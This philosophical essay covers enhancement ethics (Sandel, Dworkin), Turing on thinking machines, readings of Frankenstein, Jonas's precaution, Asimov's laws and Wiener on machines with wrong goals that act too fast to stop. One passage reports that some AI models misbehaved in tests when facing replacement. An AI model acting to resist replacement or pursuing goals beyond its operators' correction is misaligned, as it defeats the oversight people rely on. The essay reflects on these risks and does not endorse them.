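He begins by setting aside the usual objections. A gene therapy for building muscle that was as safe as lifting weights and available to everyone would not be unfair, he argues, since some athletes have always had better genes than others. Parents who designed a musical child would not take away the child's freedom to choose its own nature, because no child has that freedom. He also discusses a clinic in Virginia that sorted sperm so that parents could choose a child's sex. The sorting destroyed no embryos, and the clinic accepted only couples who wanted a daughter after having sons, or a son after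 having daughters. If this still troubles people, he reasons, the trouble must lie elsewhere, and he locates it in "the hubris of the designing parents" and their wish to master the mystery of birth.

We can set out his argument in six steps:

1. People's talents and powers are not wholly their own doing, and are in that sense gifts, whether from God, nature or luck.
2. It is good for people to appreciate this, because the appreciation keeps them humble, limits what they blame themselves and others for, and gives the fortunate a reason to share.
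3. Enhancement expresses and encourages the opposite attitude, a drive to mastery.
4. If enhancement became routine, this drive would wear away the appreciation and the goods that depend on it.
5. An act that expresses and encourages a bad attitude is wrong for that reason.
6. Enhancement is therefore wrong, even if it is safe, voluntary and open to all.

The fifth step is not in Sandel's essay in so many words, but without something like it the conclusion doesn't follow.

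Sandel allows medicine, because healing a sick child lets the child's natural capacities flourish. He also thinks parents have a duty to develop their children's talents. He borrows the theologian William F. May's distinction between accepting love, which affirms the child as it is, and transforming love, which seeks to improve it, and thinks a good parent needs both. He concedes that genetic enhancement resembles the tennis camps and exam coaching that pushy parents already buy, and concludes that those parents are also overdoing it. This is consistent, but it weakens any case for banning enhancement. Few people would ban tennis camps, so if enhancement is wrong in the same way, it may call for only disapproval.

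The philosopher Frances Kamm's *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006) examined whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement, and whether that desire could make enhancement impermissible. Sandel's own discussion of growth hormone shows why the motive is open to doubt. Doctors first gave the hormone to children who were very short because their bodies made too little of it. Some parents of healthy short boys then asked why the cause should matter, when their sons suffered just as much at school. On Sandel's view, the parents of the hormone-deficient children are healing them while the parents of the healthy boys are drifting towards mastery, yet both may be acting from ordinary concern.

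The step from a bad attitude to a wrong act is weaker still. A surgeon who operates only to become famous has a poor character, but if the operation saves the patient, the surgeon was right to perform it. An attitude does make some acts wrong. In Athens, the wish to humiliate turned a blow into hybris, but that kind of hybris has a victim who suffers the insult. A child who learns that its parents ordered it to a specification might reasonably feel similarly insulted. But Sandel also mentions a business executive who takes a memory drug to learn Mandarin before a posting to Shanghai, and it is hard to see whom that insults.

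The step in *The Case Against Perfection* therefore works only where the attitude affects somebody. Faik Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, calls Kamm's objections forceful and asks what is still worth preserving in Sandel's account. The best candidate is the fourth step, which concerns effects and does not depend on the fifth.

Sandel predicts that as people gain control over their traits, others will blame them for those traits. A coach who now criticises a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day criticise the player for being too short. Sandel reports that on some teams, players who take the field without amphetamines are already criticised for "playing naked". He also expects the fortunate to share less. People pool their health risks through insurance partly because none of them knows who will fall ill.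 If genetic tests could predict this, the healthy would leave the pool, and everyone else's premiums would soar. Sandel fears that people who had chosen their talents would similarly feel they owed nothing to the untalented, though he admits this is more speculative.

Sandel has a further worry that is harder to turn into a prediction. In the book that grew out of the essay, he writes that seeing ourselves as masters of our nature threatens to leave us "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will" (quoted in Commonweal). Someone who has redesigned a garden, a house, a body and a child may find nothing left to be surprised by. That would be a real loss, although most people are a long way from it.

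### Turing and the souls of machines

The English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered a religious objection to thinking machines in the article where he proposed his test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human being in written conversation. According to the objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think.

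As it stands, this is a theological argument that such a machine is impossible, so it leaves nothing to forbid. Turing believed none of it but answered on the believer's own terms. He thought the argument restricted God's omnipotence. If God saw fit, He could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably one with a better brain than elephants have now, and He could do the same for a suitable machine.

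Turing then answered the fear, which Mary Shelley had expressed in her 1831 preface to *Frankenstein*, that a human maker would usurp the Creator's power. He argued that people who build thinking machines would usurp God's power no more than parents do, and that both only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the comparison with parents. Kass would reject the comparison, because his whole case against cloning rests on the difference between begetting a child and designing a thing. The reply also creates a difficulty for the builder. If God might put a soul into a machine, its owner could not justify switching it off just to save money on electricity.

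Turing added that theological arguments had a poor record. In Galileo's time, people cited verses from Joshua and the Psalms to prove that the earth stands still. The comparison is fair for factual claims, because Scripture is weak evidence about what a machine can do. It has less force against a prohibition, since observation cannot show whether people are permitted to build such a machine. At least one scholar in computer science has since defended the theological objection. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Selmer Bringsjord (2010) argued for it and described Turing's refutation as rapid and merely "purported".

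Turing suspected that the theological argument was popular because people like to feel superior to the rest of creation. He connected it with what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we must hope they cannot think. He thought people who argued this way needed consolation more than refutation. Dread of the consequences is certainly a bad reason to conclude that machines will never think. But the consequences could still be dreadful if machines do think, and Turing's joke about consolation does not address that possibility.

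### Dworkin on playing God

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to explain the sense of trespass without relying on it. In *Playing God* (Prospect, 1999), he reviews the standard objections that cloning and genetic design may cause deformities, favour the rich and make people more alike. He does not think these justify a reaction as fierce as that of the European Parliament, which had called human cloning a grave violation of human rights that no circumstances could excuse. He suspects people really object to "playing God", a phrase they use for acts they consider wrong apart from any bad consequences. (Psychologists have since measured this aversion in experiments.) The phrase cannot apply to every interference with nature, because it would then condemn penicillin.

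Dworkin explains this by arguing that morality depends on a boundary between chance and choice. People take pride in natural beauty, but not in beauty they bought from a surgeon. They feel more obliged to compensate the victim of an industrial accident than a person with an inherited disease, because somebody was responsible for the accident. When science moves something from chance to choice, these judgements lose their basis. In two earlier cases, the atomic bomb changed what people thought leaders might do to protect their own soldiers, and machines that prolong dying changed what they thought about euthanasia. Both times, people talked of playing God. He concludes that the terror of genetic engineering is "a fear of losing our grip on what is wrong".

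Dworkin explains the fear but argues against giving in to it. If the old values rested on a false belief about what people can change, he argues, responsible people have to work out better ones. He calls Prometheus "the patron saint of dangerous discovery" and calls turning back cowardice.

Sandel and Dworkin both expect that more choice will bring more responsibility, and both see that genetic tests could wreck private health insurance. Dworkin would have the state provide basic insurance for everyone out of taxation, which would protect the unlucky even if the lucky no longer felt any sympathy for them. Sandel could answer that voters have to be willing to pay the tax, and that their willingness depends on the sympathy he worries will fade.

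Defenders of the old boundary also answer Dworkin that learning how to do something does not oblige anyone to do it. Biologists have known since Dolly roughly how they might clone a person. Dozens of governments have banned the attempt, and nobody is known to have succeeded. Turning back was possible and does not look like cowardice. Few people badly wanted a clone, though, so the bans required little sacrifice. People would have to give up much more under a ban on something as useful as AI.

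The defenders can also argue for delay, because even if Dworkin is right that people can build new values when the old ones fail, doing so takes time. The United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, but it did not agree with Britain and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear tests until 1963. The sense that someone is playing God may be a poor reason to ban a technology permanently, but it may still be a fair sign that the technology is arriving faster than people can decide how to use it.

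### Losses without accidents

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that Kass, Sandel and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama each give one or a few reasons against enhancement rather than weighing its pros and cons. Sandel relies almost entirely on his objection to the attitude of mastery. Their arguments do not help an assessor estimate how likely a disaster is.

They are more useful on the size of the harm, *H* in the earlier formula. Accident figures record machine failures, so they miss the losses that Sandel describes, which would come from machines that work. Suppose a family asks an AI system to write the eulogy for a grandmother. The eulogy is accurate and moving, and nobody is hurt. But the family misses the evening it would have spent remembering her and arguing about which stories were suitable for church. Better software makes this loss more likely, since fewer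 families will write their own draft.

An assessor can judge the severity of such a loss as they would any other, and research could supply some of the evidence. For example, psychologists could test whether parents who chose their child's sex are less accepting than other parents when the child disappoints them. The assessor should also count intangible gains. A grandson who writes badly, and would otherwise have stayed silent at the funeral, may be grateful for the help.

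### Overreaching as tragedy

Overreaching need not involve breaking any rule, and Eagleton, whose essay on AI as tragedy appeared in September 2026, accuses nobody of breaking one. King Charles had just spoken to the heads of the AI industry, and Eagleton opens by mocking the hope that the King might have persuaded them to serve humanity. He thinks the industry leaders' opinions hardly matter, because capitalism puts profit before people as naturally as a tiger bites.

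According to Eagleton, traditional writing about the apocalypse has God or the Antichrist bring about the end. It did not occur to the writers that humanity might do so by itself. He finds it grimly funny that an animal's own mastery should destroy it. He also contrasts AI with climate change, which is hard to make people fear because it is gradual. With AI, he thinks, there may be a single moment of catastrophe.

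His two explanations of the danger lead to different remedies. If the cause is organised greed, people could reduce the danger by regulating or replacing the economic system that rewards it, but such reforms would not remove a danger that comes from human power itself. The Soviet Union abolished most private profit and still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which suggests that greed is at most part of the cause. UnHerd's subtitle for the essay, "Mankind will always overreach", fits only the second, tragic explanation, and warning people would be pointless if it were literally true.

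## Frankenstein and the duties of a maker

Critics of technology often use Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) to warn against overreaching. Such a warning is useful only if the person who hears it could act differently, and readers of the novel disagree about what Victor Frankenstein should have done. Some think he should never have made his creature, while others think he should have stayed to look after it, or should at least have told somebody what he was doing.

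### What happens in the novel

Shelley began the story in the cold, wet summer of 1816, when a party of English writers near Geneva agreed to invent ghost stories. She was 18 and had already lost her first child (van den Belt, 2017).

Victor, a student from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter while at the University of Ingolstadt, and tells nobody. For almost two years he works in a top-floor room and neglects to write to his family. Human body parts are small and slow to work with, so he makes his creature about eight feet tall. He expects a new species to bless him as its creator, and thinks he will deserve its gratitude more completely than any father has deserved his child's.

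One November night the creature opens its eyes. Victor had chosen its features for their beauty, but they disgust him once they move, and he runs to his bedroom. The creature follows, lifts the bed curtain, grins and holds out a hand. Victor runs again and spends the night in the courtyard. When he goes back upstairs and finds the room empty, he claps his hands for joy and doesn't go looking for the creature.

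The unnamed creature wanders into the forest knowing nothing. He has to learn to tell his senses apart and discovers that fire burns as well as warms. Villagers drive him off with stones. He hides in a hovel beside the cottage of the De Laceys, a poor family, and watches them for months through a crack in the wall. He learns to speak from their lessons, secretly gathers their firewood, and reads *Paradise Lost*, which he finds in a lost bag of books. When he introduces himself to the blind old father, the man receives him kindly, but the son comes home and beats the creature with a stick. Later he pulls a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shoots him.

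Near Geneva, the creature meets Victor's young brother William and strangles him. He takes a portrait from the body and plants it on Justine, a family servant, who is convicted of the murder and executed. Victor knows she is innocent but keeps quiet about the creature because he expects people to think him mad.

The creature meets Victor on a glacier, tells him his story and asks for a female companion, promising that the two of them will go to South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees and starts building her on a Scottish island. Then he reflects that she has promised nothing, and that the pair might have children who would threaten the human race. He tears her to pieces while the creature watches. The creature kills Victor's closest friend, and then his bride on their wedding night. Victor chases him towards the North Pole, where an English explorer, Robert Walton, takes Victor aboard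 his ship and writes down his story.

Walton also hopes to benefit all mankind, by finding a passage near the pole. Ice traps the ship, some of the men die, and the crew demand that he turn south if the ship gets free. Victor makes a speech urging them to go on, but Walton gives in and resents it. A few days later, shortly before he dies, Victor tells Walton to seek happiness in tranquillity and avoid ambition, even in science. He then questions this advice, since he has failed but "another may succeed".

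### How the novel became a warning against hubris

Much of the novel's language supports the reading that Victor oversteps human limits. He talks of his "profane fingers" and his "workshop of filthy creation". He tells Walton to learn from him that knowledge is dangerous, and that a man who thinks his native town is the whole world is much happier than one who "aspires to become greater than his nature will allow". The subtitle also compares him to Prometheus.

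But the speaker is Victor, who later urges frightened sailors deeper into the ice. In the 1818 preface, written in his wife's voice, Percy Shelley asks readers not to take the hero's opinions for the author's, or to draw any conclusion against any philosophical doctrine. Victor himself calls a study unlawful if it weakens a person's affections and taste for simple pleasures. That test depends on how the study affects the person, so it would forbid stamp collecting to a man who neglected his children over it, and might allow someone to make a living creature if he stayed close to his family.

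Richard Brinsley Peake's play *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein*, which opened in London in July 1823, simplified the story. Its moral, according to a playbill, was the fatal consequence of prying too far into the mysteries of nature. Peake gave Victor a comic servant and made the creature mute, so the creature could not tell the audience what his maker owed him. This left only Victor's presumption to explain the disaster. Mary Shelley saw the play that August and enjoyed it, though she thought Peake had managed the story badly.

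In her new introduction to the revised 1831 edition, Mary Shelley wrote that any human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator" would be supremely frightening. This is the strongest support she gave the hubris reading. In the next few lines, though, she imagines the maker rushing away from his work and hoping that the spark of life will go out if he leaves it alone. Readers can therefore quote the same paragraph to blame Victor for making the creature or for deserting it.

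Mary Shelley claimed to have changed no part of the story. The events are the same, but the 1831 edition places more of the blame on destiny. In both editions, Victor recalls that his father dismissed a book by the occult writer Cornelius Agrippa as trash without explaining that modern chemistry had replaced it, and he thinks an explanation might have saved him. In the 1831 text he adds that destiny was too strong for him and had decreed his destruction, and he describes a professor's lecture on chemistry as the words of fate. Walton is also more reckless in this edition, telling Victor that the knowledge he seeks would be worth one man's life. The later text thus warns more strongly against ambition while making Victor less able to heed a warning. Victor may be making excuses, since he has ruined his family and has good reason to blame destiny instead of himself.

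James Whale's 1931 film opens with a speaker telling the audience about a man of science who tried to create a man "without reckoning upon God". The scientist's assistant later drops the healthy brain he has come to steal and takes a criminal's instead. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, complains that Hollywood substituted such material for Shelley's real subjects, which he takes to be creation, responsibility and neglect. The stolen brain changes the story's lesson. If it caused the murders, no upbringing would have prevented them, and the assistant's carelessness was mainly to blame. A writer in Physics World points out that nothing in the novel suggests the creature's brain is abnormal.

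The hubris reading still has distinguished supporters. Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, complains that nobody has heeded the novel's warning. He quotes Victor's dying advice to avoid ambition but leaves out the second half, where Victor takes it back. He argues that all Frankensteins combine real benevolence with a desire for power and glory, and his main modern example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers. Von Neumann agreed with Einstein that the scientists were creating a monster, but thought it would be unethical not to develop what they knew was feasible. Skidelsky concedes that von Neumann, had he lived, could have claimed that his work helped prevent nuclear war for seventy years. The concession is awkward because it means an overreaching maker may also have made the world safer.

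Guillermo del Toro, who directed a 2025 film of the novel, wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of "the tech bros". According to WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), he described Victor as blind, creating something without considering the consequences. A maker who did consider them would avoid this criticism but could still be accused of trespass.

### The creature's complaint

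Percy Shelley found a different moral. In a review published in 1832, ten years after his death, he wrote that the creature's crimes follow from causes sufficient to produce them, and that a person who is treated badly will become wicked. This is close to the view of Mary's father, Godwin, that circumstances and mistaken ideas cause vice. The creature tells Victor the same thing on the glacier: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Victor is moved, and admits that he feels for the first time what a creator owes to his creature.

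Winner builds his own account on this scene. He thinks the best statement of the novel's theme is on its title page, where Shelley quotes Adam's complaint in *Paradise Lost* that he never asked God to make him. Winner sees the danger in making things without enough care for the world they will enter. He thinks whole societies now behave as Victor did, putting great intelligence into an invention until it works and then no longer thinking about it. People value technology partly because it lets them forget, since someone who turns on a tap does not want to think about reservoirs.

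Inventions set conditions that everyone has to live under, which is why Winner calls technology a form of legislation. If a town puts its shops and schools ten miles from its houses and runs no buses, its residents more or less have to own cars, although no council voted to require it.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour made the idea famous in *Love Your Monsters* (Latour, 2012), an essay aimed mainly at environmentalists. He later recalled that editors had extracted it from a long book review and given it the title (Latour, 2015). The essay argues that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature, and that the talk of hubris hides this worse offence. Latour thinks modern people misunderstood mastery when they expected power over nature to free them from care, because a master depends on his dependents and has to keep attending to them. He argues that the God of the Bible did not abandon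 Creation when it went wrong, so human makers have no excuse for abandoning what they make.

Latour applies this to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen blames for unbuilt reactors. He reads the principle as permission to act before the evidence is certain, with a duty to follow the action through to its unexpected consequences, rather than as a rule to abstain. In the 1980s, French officials waited for experts to agree before acting on the danger of contaminated blood, and meanwhile hundreds of patients received blood carrying the AIDS virus.

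Commentators have applied this account to AI. In the newspaper column *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) writes, "We are Victor now," and says Victor's great failure was walking away. Budde, in *Frankenstein and AI*, agrees about Victor but points out that the novel has one maker, whereas companies, governments and competitors share the responsibility for AI so widely that nobody fully owns the consequences.

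The creature's complaint is only partly convincing, because his bad treatment explains his crimes but does not make them innocent. Winner says that the creature killed William unintentionally, but in the novel he learns the boy's surname, calls him his first victim, and exults over the body. He also frames Justine deliberately.

Victor also could not have prevented the creature's mistreatment on his own. A piece in Physics World objects to Latour's "parental interpretation" and emphasises that people rejected the creature. The villagers who threw stones had not made him, and a more devoted Victor could not have changed how strangers reacted to the creature's face.

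Latour also separates making from abandoning too sharply. A writer in The New Atlantis cites his essay while arguing that scientists and ethicists have ignored or even inverted the novel's moral teachings. Victor had done wrong before the creature woke, because he had not planned where the creature would live or who would talk to him. A duty to look after what one makes can therefore be a reason not to make it, if one cannot provide the care it would need.

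### Work that nobody could check

Victor Frankenstein hid his work from his friends, his professor and his worried father in the two years before the creature woke. A visitor to his room might at least have asked how he planned to feed the creature. Shelley contrasts him with Walton, whose letters open the novel. Walton tells his sister that he badly needs a friend to "approve or amend my plans", and admits that he is too impatient with difficulties.

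*Decolonializing Frankenstein* (Gordon, 2018) describes Walton as abandoning his voyage after hearing Victor's tale and speaking with the creature, which makes his return sound like a conversion. In the novel, Walton agrees to turn back before he has spoken to the creature, and he complains that cowardice has ruined his hopes. Victor's story has not cured him of ambition, and he goes home because his crew, who would have died with him, were able to refuse to go on.

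Outside scrutiny works less well when the outsiders share the maker's enthusiasm. Victor's professor was delighted with his progress and might have helped with the experiment rather than questioned it. The sailors were useful judges of Walton's plan because they bore its risks and would receive little of the glory.

Openness also has dangers. Victor refuses to tell Walton how he made the creature, for fear that Walton will do the same, and this seems wise. But he could have let someone judge his purpose and precautions without publishing his method. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses do something similar when they submit their plans to a safety committee.

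Scrutiny also becomes harder if nobody understands the work, including the maker. Victor says that when he made his discovery, the steps leading to it vanished from his mind and he saw only the result. In *Victor Frankenstein's Technoscientific Dream of Reason*, Nordmann sees this as part of a general pattern. He argues that science is modest because it simplifies the world until a human mind can grasp it, while "technoscience" aims at control and uses the simple pieces to build things that no mind can grasp. A programmer may understand every line of a climate model and still be unable to follow what a million lines do together. Nordmann therefore thinks that Victor resembles an alchemist more than a scientist, and that modern engineers have revived the alchemists' ambitions with better tools.

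His distinction is too sharp historically, since plenty of scientists have been immodest, but it points to a problem for anyone who wants to supervise AI. A committee couldn't learn from Victor's notes what the creature will do when a stranger hits him.

### Anders and Jonas on foresight

The German philosopher Günther Anders, who fled the Nazis in 1933, thought that the failure to foresee was built into modern technology. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can picture and mourn one dead neighbour but cannot picture a hundred thousand dead, yet a bomber crew can kill that many with less effort than it takes to strangle one man. Anders later contrasted ordinary utopians, who cannot build what they imagine, with his own generation, which could not imagine what it was building.

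On this account, makers can do more than they can imagine, and this can be true of modest people too. Victor fits the account quite well. He imagined a whole species thanking him but failed to imagine a single creature looking at him as he lay in bed.

Some experimental evidence supports Anders. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Their concern barely changed with the number of birds. Anders concluded that people have a duty to stretch their imaginations deliberately, though he could not say how far they would stretch.

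His friend Hans Jonas proposed a rule for people who cannot imagine the effects of their actions. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and with effects that a person would live to see. Technology now affects people who are not yet born. They cannot bargain, vote or return a favour, so the duty towards them cannot depend on any exchange. Jonas's model for this duty was the newborn, whose helplessness obliges anyone who can help. He concluded that people must act so that the effects of what they do are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

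Jonas added that because nobody can forecast distant effects reliably, people should give a bad forecast priority over a good one when the stakes are this high. He argued that evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, while technology takes large steps that may allow no correction. A technology also gathers momentum, so people who freely start it may be unable to stop it. Finally, he held that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence for an improvement, however great.

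In the earlier formula, Jonas would ignore *B*, the benefit that restraint gives up, whenever the harm *H* is the end of humanity. Restraint is then right whenever *p* is greater than *q*, meaning that going ahead is more likely to end in extinction than holding back is. This rule is so demanding that Jonas would apparently have to refuse a cure for cancer if it raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

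A more common objection is that the rule forbids inaction as well as action. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. If one forecast is that a superintelligent machine will kill everyone, and another is that a pandemic will kill everyone unless someone builds the machine to stop it, a government that gives priority to bad forecasts can neither build the machine nor refrain from building it.

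Jonas has a partial answer, since he allowed great gambles to avert a supreme evil and ruled them out when the aim was only improvement. A surgeon may attempt a very risky operation on a dying patient but not on a healthy one who wants to run faster. But deciding which patient humanity resembles requires estimating *p* and *q*. Jonas's preference for bad forecasts doesn't help us choose between two bad forecasts. The useful part of his rule is his refusal to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for benefits.

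### What care for an AI system could mean

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, and he called the fear of such robots the "Frankenstein complex". He reasoned that engineers put hilts on knives and insulation on wires, so they would build safety into robots too. In his stories every robot obeys three laws: it must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

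The stories are better than the theory. In *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch the selenium they need to survive. The designers have strengthened its instinct for self-protection, and there is danger near the selenium pool. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance. The first law breaks the deadlock only when one of the men deliberately walks into mortal danger. The men's rules had looked safe, but someone still had to go outside and see what the robot was doing.

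That continued attention is the most practical part of Latour's advice. A company that cared for an AI system in his sense would test it before release under conditions like those of actual use. Afterwards it would employ people to hear complaints, look for unexpected harm, and change or withdraw the system. The company needn't feel affection for the system to do this, but it would have to keep funding the work long after launch, when its best engineers would rather be working on the next model.

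Winner suggests judging a technology by whether non-experts can understand it, whether they can easily change it, and how dependent on it they become. He also proposes switching some systems off for a while to learn what they have been doing, a method he calls "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites smashed textile machinery, but Winner wants to study the results without endangering anybody. For example, managers at a hospital that uses AI to plan staff rotas might go back to pencil and paper for a quiet week and discover that nobody remembers the reason for a rule about which nurses can work together.

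A maker might also owe something to the machine itself, if it has interests. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. One of its reasons was safety, since some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Victor's creature objects to a similar threat when he reproaches Victor on the glacier for planning to kill him.

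However, raising a machine may be unlike raising a child. The historian Patricia Fara, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Victor Frankenstein’s bad habits*, compares the creature's mind to a blank slate that experience fills, and connects this with AI systems that learn. But the creature's mind was not really blank. He loves the De Laceys before anyone has been kind to him, and when he sees the old man comfort his weeping daughter, the feeling is so strong that he has to turn away. Kindness works on children partly because they are born with similar feelings, which evolved. Nobody knows whether an AI system will have such feelings, however patiently its makers train it.

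Even well-loved children sometimes turn out badly. Society survives this because one adult is about as strong as another and the police outnumber the criminals. People who care for something more powerful than themselves have to hope that it continues to wish them well. In the novel, the creature reminds Victor that he is stronger than his maker. Victor later goes to a magistrate in Geneva, who is shaken by the tale but, as Swissinfo's *Frankenstein* recounts, replies that he can do nothing against a being with such powers.

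A maker who loves his creation can also judge it poorly. Hamilton's *Love Your Scapegoats* answers Latour with a new version of the plot, in which a professor makes the creature and glories in it instead of running away, while Victor is only a nervous assistant. The professor's attachment to his monster does not help its victims. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?* adds that people who want to love their monsters must first agree on when the monsters are misbehaving. It also cites OpenAI, which at the time presented itself as a developer of safer AI, as an example of what Latour had in mind. OpenAI has since become one of the leaders in the race to superintelligence, so a caring purpose at the start may not survive competition.

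Victor sees that his duties conflict. Shortly before he dies, he says that he was bound to make the creature as happy as he could, but owed more to his fellow human beings because more happiness or misery was at stake for them. An AI company may face the same conflict if a model its users adore turns out to encourage some of them to harm themselves.

Skidelsky mentions the theory that all would have been well if Victor had cared for the creature, for example by making him a wife. But Victor had good reasons for destroying the wife he had begun to make, even though he broke a promise and consulted nobody. The creature had sworn to leave humanity alone, but she would have had a mind of her own and might have refused to honour an agreement made before she existed. Kindness would not have removed this risk, because Victor could only find out what she would do by bringing her to life.

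## The Sorcerer's Apprentice and machines that cannot be stopped

In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a broom nearly drowns the apprentice by doing what he told it to do. The fable is a simpler case of lost control than *Frankenstein* because nobody has wronged the broom. Frankenstein's creature has a grievance, so readers can wonder whether kindness would have saved everybody. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable to make an argument about computers.

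### Goethe's poem

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) begins when an old sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice alone. The apprentice has noted his master's words and gestures and wants to work wonders too. He orders an old broom to stand on two legs, grow a head and fetch water from the river for a bath, and it obeys. He mistakenly relies on a spell he learned by watching, so he knows how to start the work but has never had to end it. He also says what the water is for but not how much he wants.

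By the broom's second trip, the tub and every bowl in the house are filling fast. The apprentice tells the broom to stop, but ordinary speech has no effect on it, and he finds that he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He could have checked that he knew the word before he started.

The apprentice then mistakes the broom for an enemy. He calls it spiteful and a creature from hell, and its face frightens him, although it has only carried water. So he splits it in two with an axe and declares that he can breathe freely, but both halves stand up and run to the river. If each half carries as much as the whole broom did, the house is now flooding twice as fast. He had never tested this emergency measure, and it left him worse off than if he had done nothing.

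The apprentice shouts for his master and complains that he cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned, a line that German speakers still quote about self-inflicted trouble. The master comes in and sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words. He adds that only the old master may call them out as spirits to serve his purpose.

The happy ending depends on a good deal of luck. Somebody has to know the word, come home before the boy drowns, and still have power over two brooms instead of one. The damage also has to be repairable. The ending is no argument against magic, since the master will presumably keep using it. The apprentice's offence is to use a power he has not mastered, which might justify a long apprenticeship or a licence but hardly a ban. With a new technology, there may be no experienced master to call. Nobody has learned from practice how to stop a superintelligent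 machine, because none has been run before.

### Wiener on machines that outrun their operators

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago on the dangers of automation, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper starts by rejecting the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people concluded from this assumption that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they laughed at the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would rule mankind.

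Wiener thought that people might well be able to understand any machine they built eventually, but he worried that this could happen long after the machine had finished its task. A driver who sees a wall too late to stop will still hit it. Wiener remarked that if the apprentice had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he gets no information from them about where his legs are, so he falls over. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and not know when to press it.

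His industrial example is a bottle factory that somebody has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, Wiener wrote, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but some invented ones show how the loss arises. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. The stock of unsold bottles is then

(bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days before anyone notices.

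If the owner notices after 180 days, he has 720,000 bottles that nobody wants (4,000 a day × 180 days). If he had counted his stock every month, he would have caught the problem at about 120,000 bottles, or at 28,000 if he had counted every week. The machine and its instructions are the same in all three cases, and only the delay in feedback differs.

Speed has the same effect as delay. If the owner buys a faster line that makes 100,000 bottles a day, while sales stay at 6,000, the surplus passes 720,000 in under eight days. Suppose he can afford to write off 100,000 bottles. With the old line he had 25 days to notice the problem, and with the new one he has about a day. The off switch and the stock reports are unchanged, but he has lost most of his control over the factory because the machine is faster. The apprentice similarly sped up the flooding when he split the broom with his axe.

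The factory is a mild case, because the surplus grows by the same amount each day and the worst outcome is one bankruptcy. A process that makes more of itself leaves less time to stop it. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse, as the apprentice, chops the broom into splinters, and every splinter becomes a new broom.

### The Monkey's Paw

Wiener also argued that a machine pursues the purpose people give it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

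This argument applies to slow machines as well as fast ones. A robot lawnmower with orders to cut everything green would destroy seedlings even at walking pace, though its owner would have time to run out and save most of them. A very fast mower with the right orders would not need to be stopped. Wiener worried most about machines that have a wrong goal and act too fast for anyone to correct it.

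Wiener thought the best illustration was *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, which he retells at length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A soldier back from India shows an elderly couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death, and the soldier will not talk about his own wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells the couple that the machinery has killed their son. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish for their son back, something knocks at the door in the night, and they use the third wish to send it away.

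Wiener drew the lesson that magic gives people what they ask for, which may be neither what they intended nor what they should have asked for. The father never said that he didn't want the money if his son had to die for it, because no sane person would think of saying it. Wiener expected automatic machines, and especially machines that learn, to follow requests just as literally.

Wiener had nuclear war in mind. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If the rules counted only victory and ignored the survival of one's own side, the machine might recommend a course that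 met the rules for winning but destroyed the country. Human officers have the same difficulty with outdated games, but in earlier periods at least some of them had fought in a recent war and could tell when the game was wrong. Wiener pointed out that nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

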